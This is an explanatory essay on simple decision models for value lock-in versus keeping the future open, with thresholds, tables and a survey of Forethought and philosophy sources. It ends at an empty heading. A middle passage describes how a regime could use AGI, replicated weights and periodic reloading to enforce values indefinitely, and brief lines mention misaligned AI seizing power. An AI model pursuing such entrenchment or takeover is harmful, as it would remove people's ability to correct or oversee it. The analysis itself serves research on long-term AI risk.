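# Locking in values early or keeping the future open: simple decision models

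## What is being chosen, and how outcomes are scored

Value lock-in is an event that settles, for a very long time, which values govern a society. Most writing on it comes from philosophers and AI researchers who study humanity's long-term future and suspect that advanced AI will make lock-in possible on a scale no past regime could manage. A society with that ability would have to choose between fixing its values early and keeping the future open, so that later people could still change them.

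Either course can go badly. A society that locks in its values also locks in any mistakes they contain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, gives the example that if AI systems had been trained in the 1960s, they would have absorbed the moral defects of that decade, and many people at the time would have seen nothing wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill likewise argued in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that trying to lock in today's best guesses risks entrenching errors that nobody can yet see.

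Keeping the future open is also risky, because whoever comes later may hold worse values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill notes that choosing not to lock in one's values might even seem reckless, since a fascist regime could take over later. Society can also decline without a bad actor. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "value erosion", in which people hand one social function after another to more competent AI systems and gradually lose things worth keeping. The usual advice is still to wait, because people will understand more later. However, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some agreements, like insurance, work only while the outcome is uncertain.

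### What counts as lock-in

MacAskill considers the best available definition of lock-in to be the one given by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. Before the event, that feature could plausibly turn out in many ways, but afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any serious probability. In global value lock-in, powerful actors might at first end up with many different values, but after the event they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't require lock-in to be eternal, and also counts cases that last millions of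 years and substantially affect how good the future is.

The probabilities in this definition are the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. The definition applies whether the remaining possibilities are good or bad. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event, and so would a scattering of independent space colonies that made global coordination permanently impossible. A decision model therefore needs a separate number for how good the remaining possibilities are.

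In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future being almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is meant to be able to make the change. For example, an AI designed to dislike certain changes might have the power to make them but never use it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly freezes his current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it will probably not change its mind, though it remains willing to.

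MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because "lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, and in some of the cases that concern him most, people in power could change course but don't. He has in mind effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. For example, if either the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence, the system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country became dominant could still make a lasting difference to the value of the future. Lock-in also isn't sharply separated from weaker forms of path-dependence, so a model that treats it as either present or absent is a simplification.

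The alternative to locking in values now may well be a later lock-in, by people who know more or who want something else. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state, it should expect to end up in one over a long enough period. For example, if the yearly chance were one in a thousand, the society would have about a 37% chance of still being open after 1,000 years, and less than one chance in 20,000 after 10,000 years.

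### How AI could make lock-in last

Past attempts to lock in a particular future failed because leaders died and their successors disagreed with them, supporters rebelled, or foreign armies invaded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. MacAskill describes how advanced AI could remove several of these causes of failure at once.

A power or alliance that dominates the world militarily could try to use AGI to make a constitution hold indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would also give the AGI the means to do so, perhaps by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when the constitution's meaning is disputed. It would store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) in many places, so that no single accident could destroy them all. Because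 the working systems would keep learning, which might shift their goals, the regime would periodically reload the original AGI and use it to check them. MacAskill compares this check to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

Keeping several copies protects well against random damage. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption (again an illustrative number), a majority of three copies will be corrupt only about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Changes that come from learning are harder to prevent. Human values seem hard to separate from habits, intuitions and factual beliefs, and if an AI's goals are similar, ordinary experience could alter them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences. An institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, or give several fresh copies of the original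 the same facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. An institution that feared drift enough could suppress the arguments that cause it, and in the extreme could halt philosophy and technological progress.

The three authors consider their arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution solid, but are less certain about giving an AI the intended goals and keeping those goals in place. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, since even a completely stagnant society could achieve it. They think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible if no alien civilisation interferes. Lock-in also depends on the still unsolved alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. They expect that enough time and effort would solve the version lock-in requires,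 because human-level systems would suffice and a dominant institution could use slow, inefficient methods. If nobody solves it in time, they think the more likely result is rule by misaligned AI.

These are claims about what is feasible, and people might never choose to do it. But they wouldn't have to choose all of it at once. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". One ingredient already exists in a mild form, since the AI company Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write it, discussed such documents in a 2026 lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. A developer can still revise such a document and train a new model on the revision, which the imagined regime would prevent.

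### Fixed values and procedures for revising them

A constitution can list values or set rules for changing them. Rules for change are attractive to people who distrust their own moral views. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building such an institution would require some of the same methods as locking in specific values. But methods for preventing drift can block all changes, including those that come from learning something, so somebody has to decide in advance which changes count as corruption and which as progress.

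That decision is itself partly a decision about values. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, separates learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs, from "becoming", which means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can greatly speed up learning, but he argues that no single procedure for becoming has a special claim to be the right one. An AI might simulate a person's future reflection and report that she would come to value a particular crystalline structure above all else, but hearing this does not make her value it now. A different procedure might give a different answer, and she would still have to choose which to trust. Torges allows that AI could help people discover moral facts, if such facts exist, but they would still have to care enough to act on them.

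So a society that locks in a procedure still faces the problem of choosing values. But if the procedure is sound, it may later correct mistakes in the values it currently yields, whereas mistakes in a fixed list would remain. A procedure narrows the future more when its results are more predictable, and one that leads nearly everyone to the same conclusions could narrow it as much as a fixed list would. Models are simplest if "lock-in" refers only to fixed values and a working revision procedure counts as an open future, since later decision-makers can still change what governs them. Temporary commitments and partial lock-ins fall between the two.

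### Scoring a future

To compare the options, a model needs a common scale for futures as different as extinction and paradise. *Better Futures* (Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives extinction a score of 0 if humanity leaves no morally valuable successor, and gives the best feasible future a score of 1. "Best feasible" means about as good as the 99.99th percentile of what a well-informed observer would consider possible. Futures worse than extinction get negative scores. A future above 0.9 is "near-best" and one above 0.5 is "mostly great".

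Gambles define the scores between 0 and 1. A future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. On this scale, even a very good future can score low. A future in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily on a restored Earth and beyond, with no war and little animal suffering, scores below 0.5 if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Many people will find it hard to accept that the coin toss is better, and whether it is depends on one's moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. They add that someone who ranks the gamble higher may still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

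The scale also assumes that a moral view can rank any two prospects and that its rankings are consistent. Some reasonable views can't rank every pair, because they imply that certain outcomes are incomparable.

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. In an example from MacAskill, with numbers close to his own views, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century. The future scores 0.1 if humanity avoids catastrophe and roughly 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving future as good as possible, a score of 1, would raise it to 0.8. That gain of 0.72 is 36 times as large. A model of lock-in compares the expected value of fixing values with that of staying open.

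In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson raises a serious objection to the whole method, arguing that for some moral views the sum may not exist. If the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad futures shrink too slowly as the stakes grow, the average has no defined value, and expected value theory then ranks no real-world option above any other. He argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind. A model with a handful of outcomes and finite scores avoids this problem only because its builder has left out the extreme outcomes.

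### The parameters, and where the models come from

The models depend mainly on four quantities. The first, *p*, is the credence, or degree of belief, that the values on offer are near-optimal, meaning that pursuing them would bring about a future that scores close to 1. On a fussy moral view, *p* will tend to be low because few sets of values qualify. The second is the erosion rate, δ, the yearly chance that a society with near-optimal values loses them. The third is the correction rate, *c*, the yearly chance that an open society with mistaken values comes to hold near-optimal ones. The fourth, *k*, is the chance that a mistaken lock-in is undone, which may be zero. Erosion and correction together affect how likely an open future is to end up near the best, and in the simplest model lock-in is the better choice when *p* exceeds that likelihood.

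The last quantity is curvature, γ, which measures how quickly further improvements lose value as outcomes get better. If ideal use of half the available resources achieves 0.8 of the best feasible value, a guarantee of half the resources is better than a 70% chance of all of them and a 30% chance of none. If value is linear in resources, half of them are worth 0.5 and the gamble is better.

No standard model combines these quantities, but three related kinds of model each address part of the problem. In economic models of delegation, each generation either makes an irreversible decision or passes it to the next, which will know more but may want something different. Models of option value deal with the benefit of waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974, as *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently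 as information arrives has positive value, and Dixit and Pindyck generalised the idea in 1994 by treating such commitments like financial options. Standard option-value models assume that whoever chooses later will share the goals of whoever waited, which may not hold when values can change. Models of persistence follow how long an effect lasts before later events erase it. They include the yearly chances, but they still need a value scale because a long-lasting effect can be a bad one. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a whole civilisation, and the numbers used in such models are mostly judgements or illustrations.

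## The simplest comparison and its threshold

Suppose a society must decide once, today, whether to lock in its values, and each choice has only two possible outcomes. Locking in leads to a future worth 1 if the values are near-optimal, which has probability *p*, and worth *b* otherwise. Staying open leads to a future worth 1 with probability *q*, and worth *d* otherwise. This decision tree is illustrative, as are its numbers, except those with a cited source.

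The expected values of the two courses are:

- Lock-in: *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- Open future: *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*

Lock-in is better when the first sum is larger. Moving everything that contains *p* to one side gives *p*(1 − *b*) > *q*(1 − *d*) + *d* − *b*. A failed lock-in scores less than 1, so 1 − *b* is positive, and dividing by it gives the threshold:

*p* > [*q*(1 − *d*) + *d* − *b*] / (1 − *b*)

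If the two failures are equally bad (*b* = *d*), the numerator simplifies to *q*(1 − *b*) and the rule becomes *p* > *q*. Otherwise the threshold is *q* plus (1 − *q*)(*d* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). The second term is positive when a failed lock-in is worse than a failed open future, and negative when it is better.

### Three cases

If both failures are worth nothing (*b* = *d* = 0) and *q* is 0.1, the threshold is also 0.1. On these assumptions, a society that gave its values a 15% chance of being near-optimal should lock them in, because its chance of a worthless future would be 85%, compared with 90% if it kept the future open.

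The result depends on there being almost no futures with a value between the best and the worthless. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi call a view of this kind "Dichotomy" and reject it, partly because different groups may divide up the resources of space. If some groups use their share ideally and others waste theirs, the future as a whole has an intermediate value.

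That possibility leads to the second case. Suppose an open future that falls short still leaves a fifth of all resources with groups that use them ideally, while the rest produces nothing of value. If value is proportional to resources, *d* is 0.2. With *b* = 0 and *q* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.28, and a credence of 15% is no longer nearly enough. (MacAskill and Assadi add that some groups might produce things that are actively bad, which would pull *d* down again.)

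In the third case, a failed open future is worth nothing (*d* = 0), but a failed lock-in is worse than extinction (*b* = −0.5). A score of −0.5 means that extinction is as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the failed lock-in and a one-third chance of the best feasible future. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold is (0.1 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.40. Lock-in therefore needs four times the credence it needed in the first case, although the open future is just as likely to succeed.

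### How bad a failed lock-in would be

Raising *p*, the probability that the locked-in values are right, by 0.01 adds 0.01 × (1 − *b*) to the expected value of lock-in. Raising *b*, the value of locking in the wrong ones, by 0.01 adds 0.01 × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, those gains are 0.01 and 0.009. So people who can't make a constitution more likely to be right might do about as much good by making the wrong version less harmful, for instance by including a ban on cruelty that holds whatever else the constitution requires. When *b* is larger than *p*, a small improvement in *b* is worth more than an equal improvement in *p*.

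Only the average value of an open future affects the comparison, so *q* and *d* combine into one number, V = *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*. The threshold is then (V − *b*)/(1 − *b*). V is 0.1 in the first and third cases and 0.28 in the second.

| Value of a failed lock-in (*b*) | Threshold if V = 0.1 | Threshold if V = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| −0.1 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
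| −1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

At the top of the table, a failed lock-in is as good as the average open future when V = 0.1, so lock-in can't be worse than that average and the threshold falls to zero. Someone with an easygoing moral view might judge a decent but unimaginative regime this way. Towards the bottom, the prospects of the open future hardly matter, because the choice depends almost entirely on avoiding the bad lock-in.

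The relevant row may be far down the table. MacAskill and Assadi think it very implausible that badness has a lower limit. They imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. They find it at least fairly plausible that ten times as many such beings would be ten times as bad. If goodness has a ceiling that an ordinary happy civilisation nearly reaches, and badness has no floor, the worst feasible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Almost no level of credence in the values, however high, would then justify locking them in if doing so even slightly raised the risk of that outcome.

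A reader who commented on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper posted on the EA Forum, doubted that such futures are likely. The reader argued that if a life is worse than nothing when the person living it would rather die, then beings who are able to end their lives will not go on living such lives in large numbers. The one exception the reader allowed was suffering created deliberately as a threat. The argument is weaker for lock-in than for the future in general, because a regime that controls everything could also prevent beings from ending their lives.

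The comparison depends on moral weights as well as forecasts. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill reports a personal estimate from draft work that bads such as suffering should count for roughly 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. If a failed lock-in consisted purely of bads and scored −0.1 with equal weights, his weights would lower its score to between −0.4 and −1. For V = 0.1, the threshold would then rise from 0.18 to between 0.36 and 0.55. MacAskill also expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, which is a reason to score most failures closer to zero.

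Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* guessed that most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. In the second case that would put *b* below 0.03, so setting it to zero would be a fair approximation. Nobody has better evidence than such guesses, and the answer surely depends on who does the locking in. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* says that an AI that seized power might have alien values and produce nothing of value, and that this is less likely with a human. It adds that a takeover should lower one's opinion of whoever carried it out, human or AI. Similarly, a group's eagerness to make its values permanent may be a reason to think less of that group.

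None of this counts against lock-in if an open future could fail just as badly, for example through a fascist takeover. If *b* and *d* are both −0.5, the threshold returns to 0.1. Terrible outcomes are therefore a reason to avoid lock-in only if lock-in makes them more likely or worse.

### Survival and flourishing

A published model divides up the value of the future differently. In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell write it as a product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing:

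value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance that nothing happens by 2100 to guarantee a future of almost no value, meaning within 0.1 percentage points of zero. F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. The overall expected value is a sum over survival and non-survival, but the non-survival term is about zero, which leaves S × F. The comparison leaves out the chance of surviving the much longer period after 2100. It assumes that this chance is the same whichever action people take, and multiplying every option by the same constant doesn't change their ranking.

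In MacAskill's earlier example, where S = 80% and F = 10%, raising F to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1.

Lock-in could raise S while lowering F. *The Case for Tyranny*, by the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), gives a reason to expect S to rise. Technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and nearly all of it can be used for harm. Eventually, he argues, a single person will be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. Restricting only the dangerous technologies may fail because nobody can foresee them all, and defence usually costs more than attack. The remaining option, in his argument, is to monitor everyone closely, including officials. Huemer doesn't welcome this conclusion and asks readers to suggest a better one.

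The economist Bryan Caplan fears the effect on F. Writing on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that uniting countries against threats to humanity may be more dangerous than the threats themselves. His 5% is an overall probability, so we can't tell from it how much uniting would add to the danger. In the model, if uniting removed a 1% risk of extinction, an extra one-percentage-point chance of a permanent and worthless tyranny would cancel the gain. If the tyranny were worse than extinction, a smaller increase would cancel it.

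MacAskill and Assadi give a numerical example of trading lower extinction risk for a worse future. In it, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If F is the value of the future when civilisation survives without the government, the expected value is 0.99F without the government and 0.95F with it, so forming the government is a mistake. They use this example to argue against "Maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because following that rule would mean forming the government.

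The verdict depends on the numbers chosen. With the same 5% loss, the government would be worth having if it removed a risk above 5%, and MacAskill's own example has a 20% risk of catastrophe this century. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* expects some increases in global cooperation to be worth their risks, but is unsure how to weigh the two dangers against each other. The product S × F gives the exchange rate, but using it requires estimating how much each factor would change.

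The two models can be combined by letting *p*, *q*, *b* and *d* describe only futures in which humanity survives. The threshold formula then changes only in that V is multiplied by the chance of surviving in an open future and divided by the chance of surviving under lock-in. Suppose lock-in raised the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. In the second case, the threshold would fall from 0.28 to 0.22. In the third, it would fall only from 0.40 to 0.39, because raising the chance of survival also raises the chance of living under a regime worse than extinction.

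Even the smaller of those benefits may be an overestimate. MacAskill and Trammell point out that a world which needs saving is probably a badly run one. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Anyone who learns that they have just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% sure that they live in the badly run world, and their estimate of F should drop from 10% to 1.9%. This discount might apply only partly to lock-in, since lock-in changes how the surviving world is run. But people in a badly run world seem less likely to choose good values to lock in.

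Two features of the model make it awkward for this choice. First, it counts a mistaken lock-in that leaves almost no value as a failure to survive, even if billions of people are alive under it, but counts a slightly better or much worse one against F. Forethought's *Supplement*, as posted on the EA Forum, acknowledges in a footnote that this way of sorting takeovers and coups can be unintuitive. The sorting changes the two factors much more than it changes their product. The assumption about later centuries is a bigger problem, because a regime built to last for millions of years could easily alter the chance of surviving them. A comparison involving lock-in should therefore put that chance back as a third factor. If lock-in doubled that chance and *b* were zero, the threshold would halve.

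### What a single choice leaves out

The static model does not represent time. It has no separate branch for a society that keeps near-optimal values for 10,000 years and then loses them, or for one that corrects a mistake after a century. Both possibilities have to be included in *q* and *d*, although they depend on yearly chances of erosion and correction.

In the static model, *q* also reflects learning. It moves up or down with both what later people may learn and the chance that their aims will differ. Jaime Sevilla's *Modelling vantage points* gives these two factors separate parameters.

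The model also does not allow a society to lock in some values and leave others open, or to commit for a limited period, though these may be the realistic choices. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government. They think this strengthens the case for governing the project under an explicitly temporary arrangement, which the project's members would renegotiate after a set number of years.

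Other actors can change the answer drastically. Suppose that, if the society in the second case stays open, a rival has a 30% chance of locking in values worth −0.5. The value of staying open then falls from 0.28 to 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.046, and the threshold falls to under 5%. Each rival could make the same calculation about the others, and all of them might then rush to lock in values that none of them trusts much.

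Finally, the second case assumed that a fifth of the resources yields a fifth of the value. If returns to resources diminish fast enough, that fifth might be worth 0.5, and the threshold would rise from 0.28 to 0.55.

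## How likely present values are to be near-optimal

The static model takes *p* as given. To estimate it, a society needs a standard for judging values, and *p* can be close to 1 by one standard and close to 0 by another.

### Whose values set the standard

If people judge every future by what they value today, *p* is close to 1, because a society that pursues its present values will mostly achieve them. It falls short of 1 only because people can misdescribe what they want or write a constitution that fails to secure it. Any later change of values counts as a loss, and *q* is the chance that an open future serves today's values anyway.

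The best argument for this standard is that people care about particular things, such as their families or the natural world, rather than about "the good", whatever that turns out to be. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a partner a birthday present. The buyer may suspect that years of ethical reflection would remove any reason to favour a partner over a stranger, and may still not want to act on that conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find their idealised selves undesirably alien. But a slave-owning society could have used the same standard to give its own values a *p* near 1. People within a society also disagree, so each faction would give its own values a high *p* and its rivals' values a low one.

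A second standard is what people would value if they knew more and had thought for longer. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends it with the example of a person about to drink something they don't know is poisoned. They have a reason not to drink it, because they wouldn't want to if they knew more. By this standard *p* can be low and a change of values can be progress. But different ways of reflecting may lead the same person to different values, a difficulty Torges also raises.

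The third standard is moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone believes. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, supports it with the case of Nazis who sincerely believed they were improving the human condition. He argues that their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but that their lives were still moral failures. If such facts exist, a whole society can be badly wrong without any of its members noticing.

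A society has to use the same standard for *p* and *q*, whichever standard it picks. Someone who scores lock-in by present values and the open future by moral facts might compare 0.95 with 0.1, but the two numbers measure different things.

A person who is unsure which standard is right could average across them, weighting each by their credence in it. Suppose that *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.05 by present values, while *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.15 by moral facts. If both kinds of failure are worth nothing, any credence above 10% in the present-values standard favours lock-in. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important by both standards. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such assumptions are arbitrary and can reverse a decision.

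### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has a proposal that avoids choosing one moment's values. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a series of selves who take turns making decisions. Each self has a utility function *u*, which assigns every outcome a number for how much that self values it. The self now in charge should use a weighted average:

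U(outcome) = *w*₁*u*₁(outcome) + *w*₂*u*₂(outcome) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(outcome)

Pettigrew's weights for a person's different selves add up to 1, but he doesn't say exactly what they should be. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because they made sacrifices. His main example is someone who doesn't want to be a parent but knows that adopting a child would change that. The score for adopting includes the utilities of the later selves who would exist only if the adoption went ahead. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post about the same idea on the blog Open for Debate, he says that societies trying to shape humanity's far future face related problems.

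Awkwardly, the formula can favor lock-in even if future people would be just as happy with an open future. Suppose, for illustration, that present people score lock-in at 0.9 and an open future at 0.3, while future people give 0.9 to whichever world they grow up in. If present people have weight *w* and future people have the rest, lock-in scores 0.9 and the open future scores 0.9 − 0.6*w*. Lock-in therefore wins whenever *w* is above zero, because a regime that shapes people's values also produces people who approve of it. The answer changes only if people in an open future would be sufficiently happier with their world than people under lock-in would be with theirs. One could exclude approval that a regime has engineered, but that requires a standard other than people's existing preferences.

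Pettigrew also gives a reason to resist lock-in. He criticises "resolute choice", the theory that a person should pick the plan they now like best and then follow it exactly. Under this theory, a person would have to adopt a plan for their whole life as soon as one became available, and could never again rationally act on a new preference. He sees no reason for "the dead hand of the past" to have so much control. Locking in values would impose a similar plan on a civilisation.

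### Past and present moral catastrophes

There are good reasons to think *p* is low if we judge present values by idealised values or moral facts. Williams argues that our society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument is inductive. Nearly every society we know of oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, launched needless wars or approved of torture, and many of those responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they couldn't see how much they still had wrong. Some generation might be the first to get everything right, but Williams expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

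Williams's second argument is that a society can go wrong in many separate ways. It could be mistaken about abortion, prisons, animals, global poverty or its duties to future generations, and on many of these questions it could err in either direction. If we are 95% confident of avoiding catastrophic error on each of 15 independent questions, the chance of avoiding it on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams considers this optimistic because a full list would be longer and some of the errors are more than 5% likely. Some are also mutually exclusive, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which raises the chance that we are making at least one. If all 15 errors were mutually exclusive, the chance of avoiding every one would fall to 25%. If they tended to occur together, it could be as high as 95%.

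The 46% is not an estimate of *p*. Williams counts errors about facts as well as values. A society with excellent values could still harm animals because it misunderstood their minds, and locking in its values would not necessarily lock in that mistake. But a society could also avoid catastrophe with values that are far from optimal, so *p* could easily be lower than 46%.

The argument also doesn't depend on one moral outlook. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different views all see a moral catastrophe in the world today. Opponents of abortion object to over 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists object to the destruction of ecosystems, and most religious believers think that most people follow the wrong faith or none. These views can't all be right, but the world is doing badly if any of them is.

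### Value as a product of factors

A future could avoid all the familiar wrongs and still lose most of its possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that value may be a product of several fairly independent factors, so one very low score makes the whole product low. In their example, six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. That person's overall wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to that of the happiest people.

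In one toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but their expected product halves with each added factor. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034.

The factors could include how many people should exist, what makes a life go well, who should own the resources of space and how to treat digital minds. Often every answer to such a question carries a serious risk. For example, if digital minds matter morally and people treat them as property, most of the possible value may be lost. If digital minds instead get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber everyone else and take control, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important.

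A similar calculation gives an illustrative *p*. Suppose a set of values has to be right about ten independent factors, and has an 80% chance of being right about each. The chance of being right about all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. For *p* to reach 0.5, the chance for each factor would have to be about 93%.

| Chance of being right on each factor | 5 factors | 10 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
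| 80% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Nobody knows how many factors there are, and dividing the same moral questions more finely lowers *p* unless the chance of getting each one right is also raised. The result also depends on whether the factors are independent. Suppose a society is equally likely to be careful, with a 95% chance of getting each factor right, or careless, with a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the chance of getting all ten right rises to 0.31, because the careful society tends to get all ten right.

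A wrong answer may also lose only part of the future's value. If each mistake halves that value, the expected value of locking in the ten-factor values is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, although *p* is still 0.11. A failed lock-in is then worth about 0.27 on average, which lowers the threshold for lock-in. But the same assumption has to apply to an open future, whose failures would also be milder.

### The case for easygoing views

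If the right moral view is easygoing, *p* could be much higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one such view, "easygoing liberalism", on which what matters is that people can live the lives they want. Material abundance and individual freedom would then be nearly enough, and the happy, peaceful future that scored below 0.5 on fussier views would count as mostly great. Someone who mainly wants good lives for themselves and the people close to them, and nothing terrible to happen elsewhere, might also be easy to satisfy.

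The idea that a happy and peaceful future would be near-optimal has a lot of intuitive appeal, because on some fussy views, which count very few futures as near-optimal, it would be worth giving up that future for a coin toss between the best future and extinction, or even for a 0.001% chance of a near-best one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but argue that few plausible views are easygoing once spelled out. Such a view needs a low ceiling on how much good humanity can add, and it must subtract bad things from good ones before applying the ceiling. Oddly, if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, adding one small utopia around a single star would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If the view applies the ceiling only to good things and counts bad things separately,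 a tiny share of bad things can prevent a mostly great future.

That is a serious problem for easygoing views that fit the value scale, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people's views probably don't fit it. Someone with looser views might reasonably say that a wide range of futures are good enough without having a formula for it.

People who are unsure could again average across views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person splits their credence equally between three views, which score the happy, peaceful future at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so giving the easygoing views substantial credence can make a decent lock-in look quite good. However, this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this and think the fussy view should probably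 count for more.

### What an open future is likely to achieve

A low *p* isn't enough to favour keeping the future open, because *q* may be low too. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate closer to 10%, and after analysing them in more depth he lowered it slightly, to 5–10%.

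These figures are expected values, not estimates of *q*. If every future that falls short is worth nothing, an expected value of 8% implies a *q* of 0.08. If those futures are worth 0.03 on average, *q* is about 0.05, and if they average −0.05, it is about 0.12. The figures also cover all surviving futures, including those in which somebody locks in bad values early. The expected value of a future that stays open may therefore be higher than 5–10%.

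Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the right values and act on them. Current agreement is weak evidence of future convergence, because people have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If there are moral facts, they may be so strange that people won't care when they learn them, or will avoid learning them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start with different intuitions to end up with the same precise values. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and each might then see the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

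Greater wealth might make people more altruistic, since they would run out of things to buy for themselves. But billionaires today give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year at a 5% return, and future technology will provide new ways to spend money selfishly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. A minority with the right values could get much of what it wants by bargaining with everyone else. For example, most people might be content with a utopia in the Milky Way and let a small group of utilitarians use all the other galaxies. But trade works less well when several groups each want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Trade also creates opportunities for extortion. If people devoted 1% of resources to carrying out threats, the future would lose only about 2% of its value if good and bad things count equally, but it would be worse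 than extinction if bad things count 100 times as much.

### The 2026 argument that current values would miss most value

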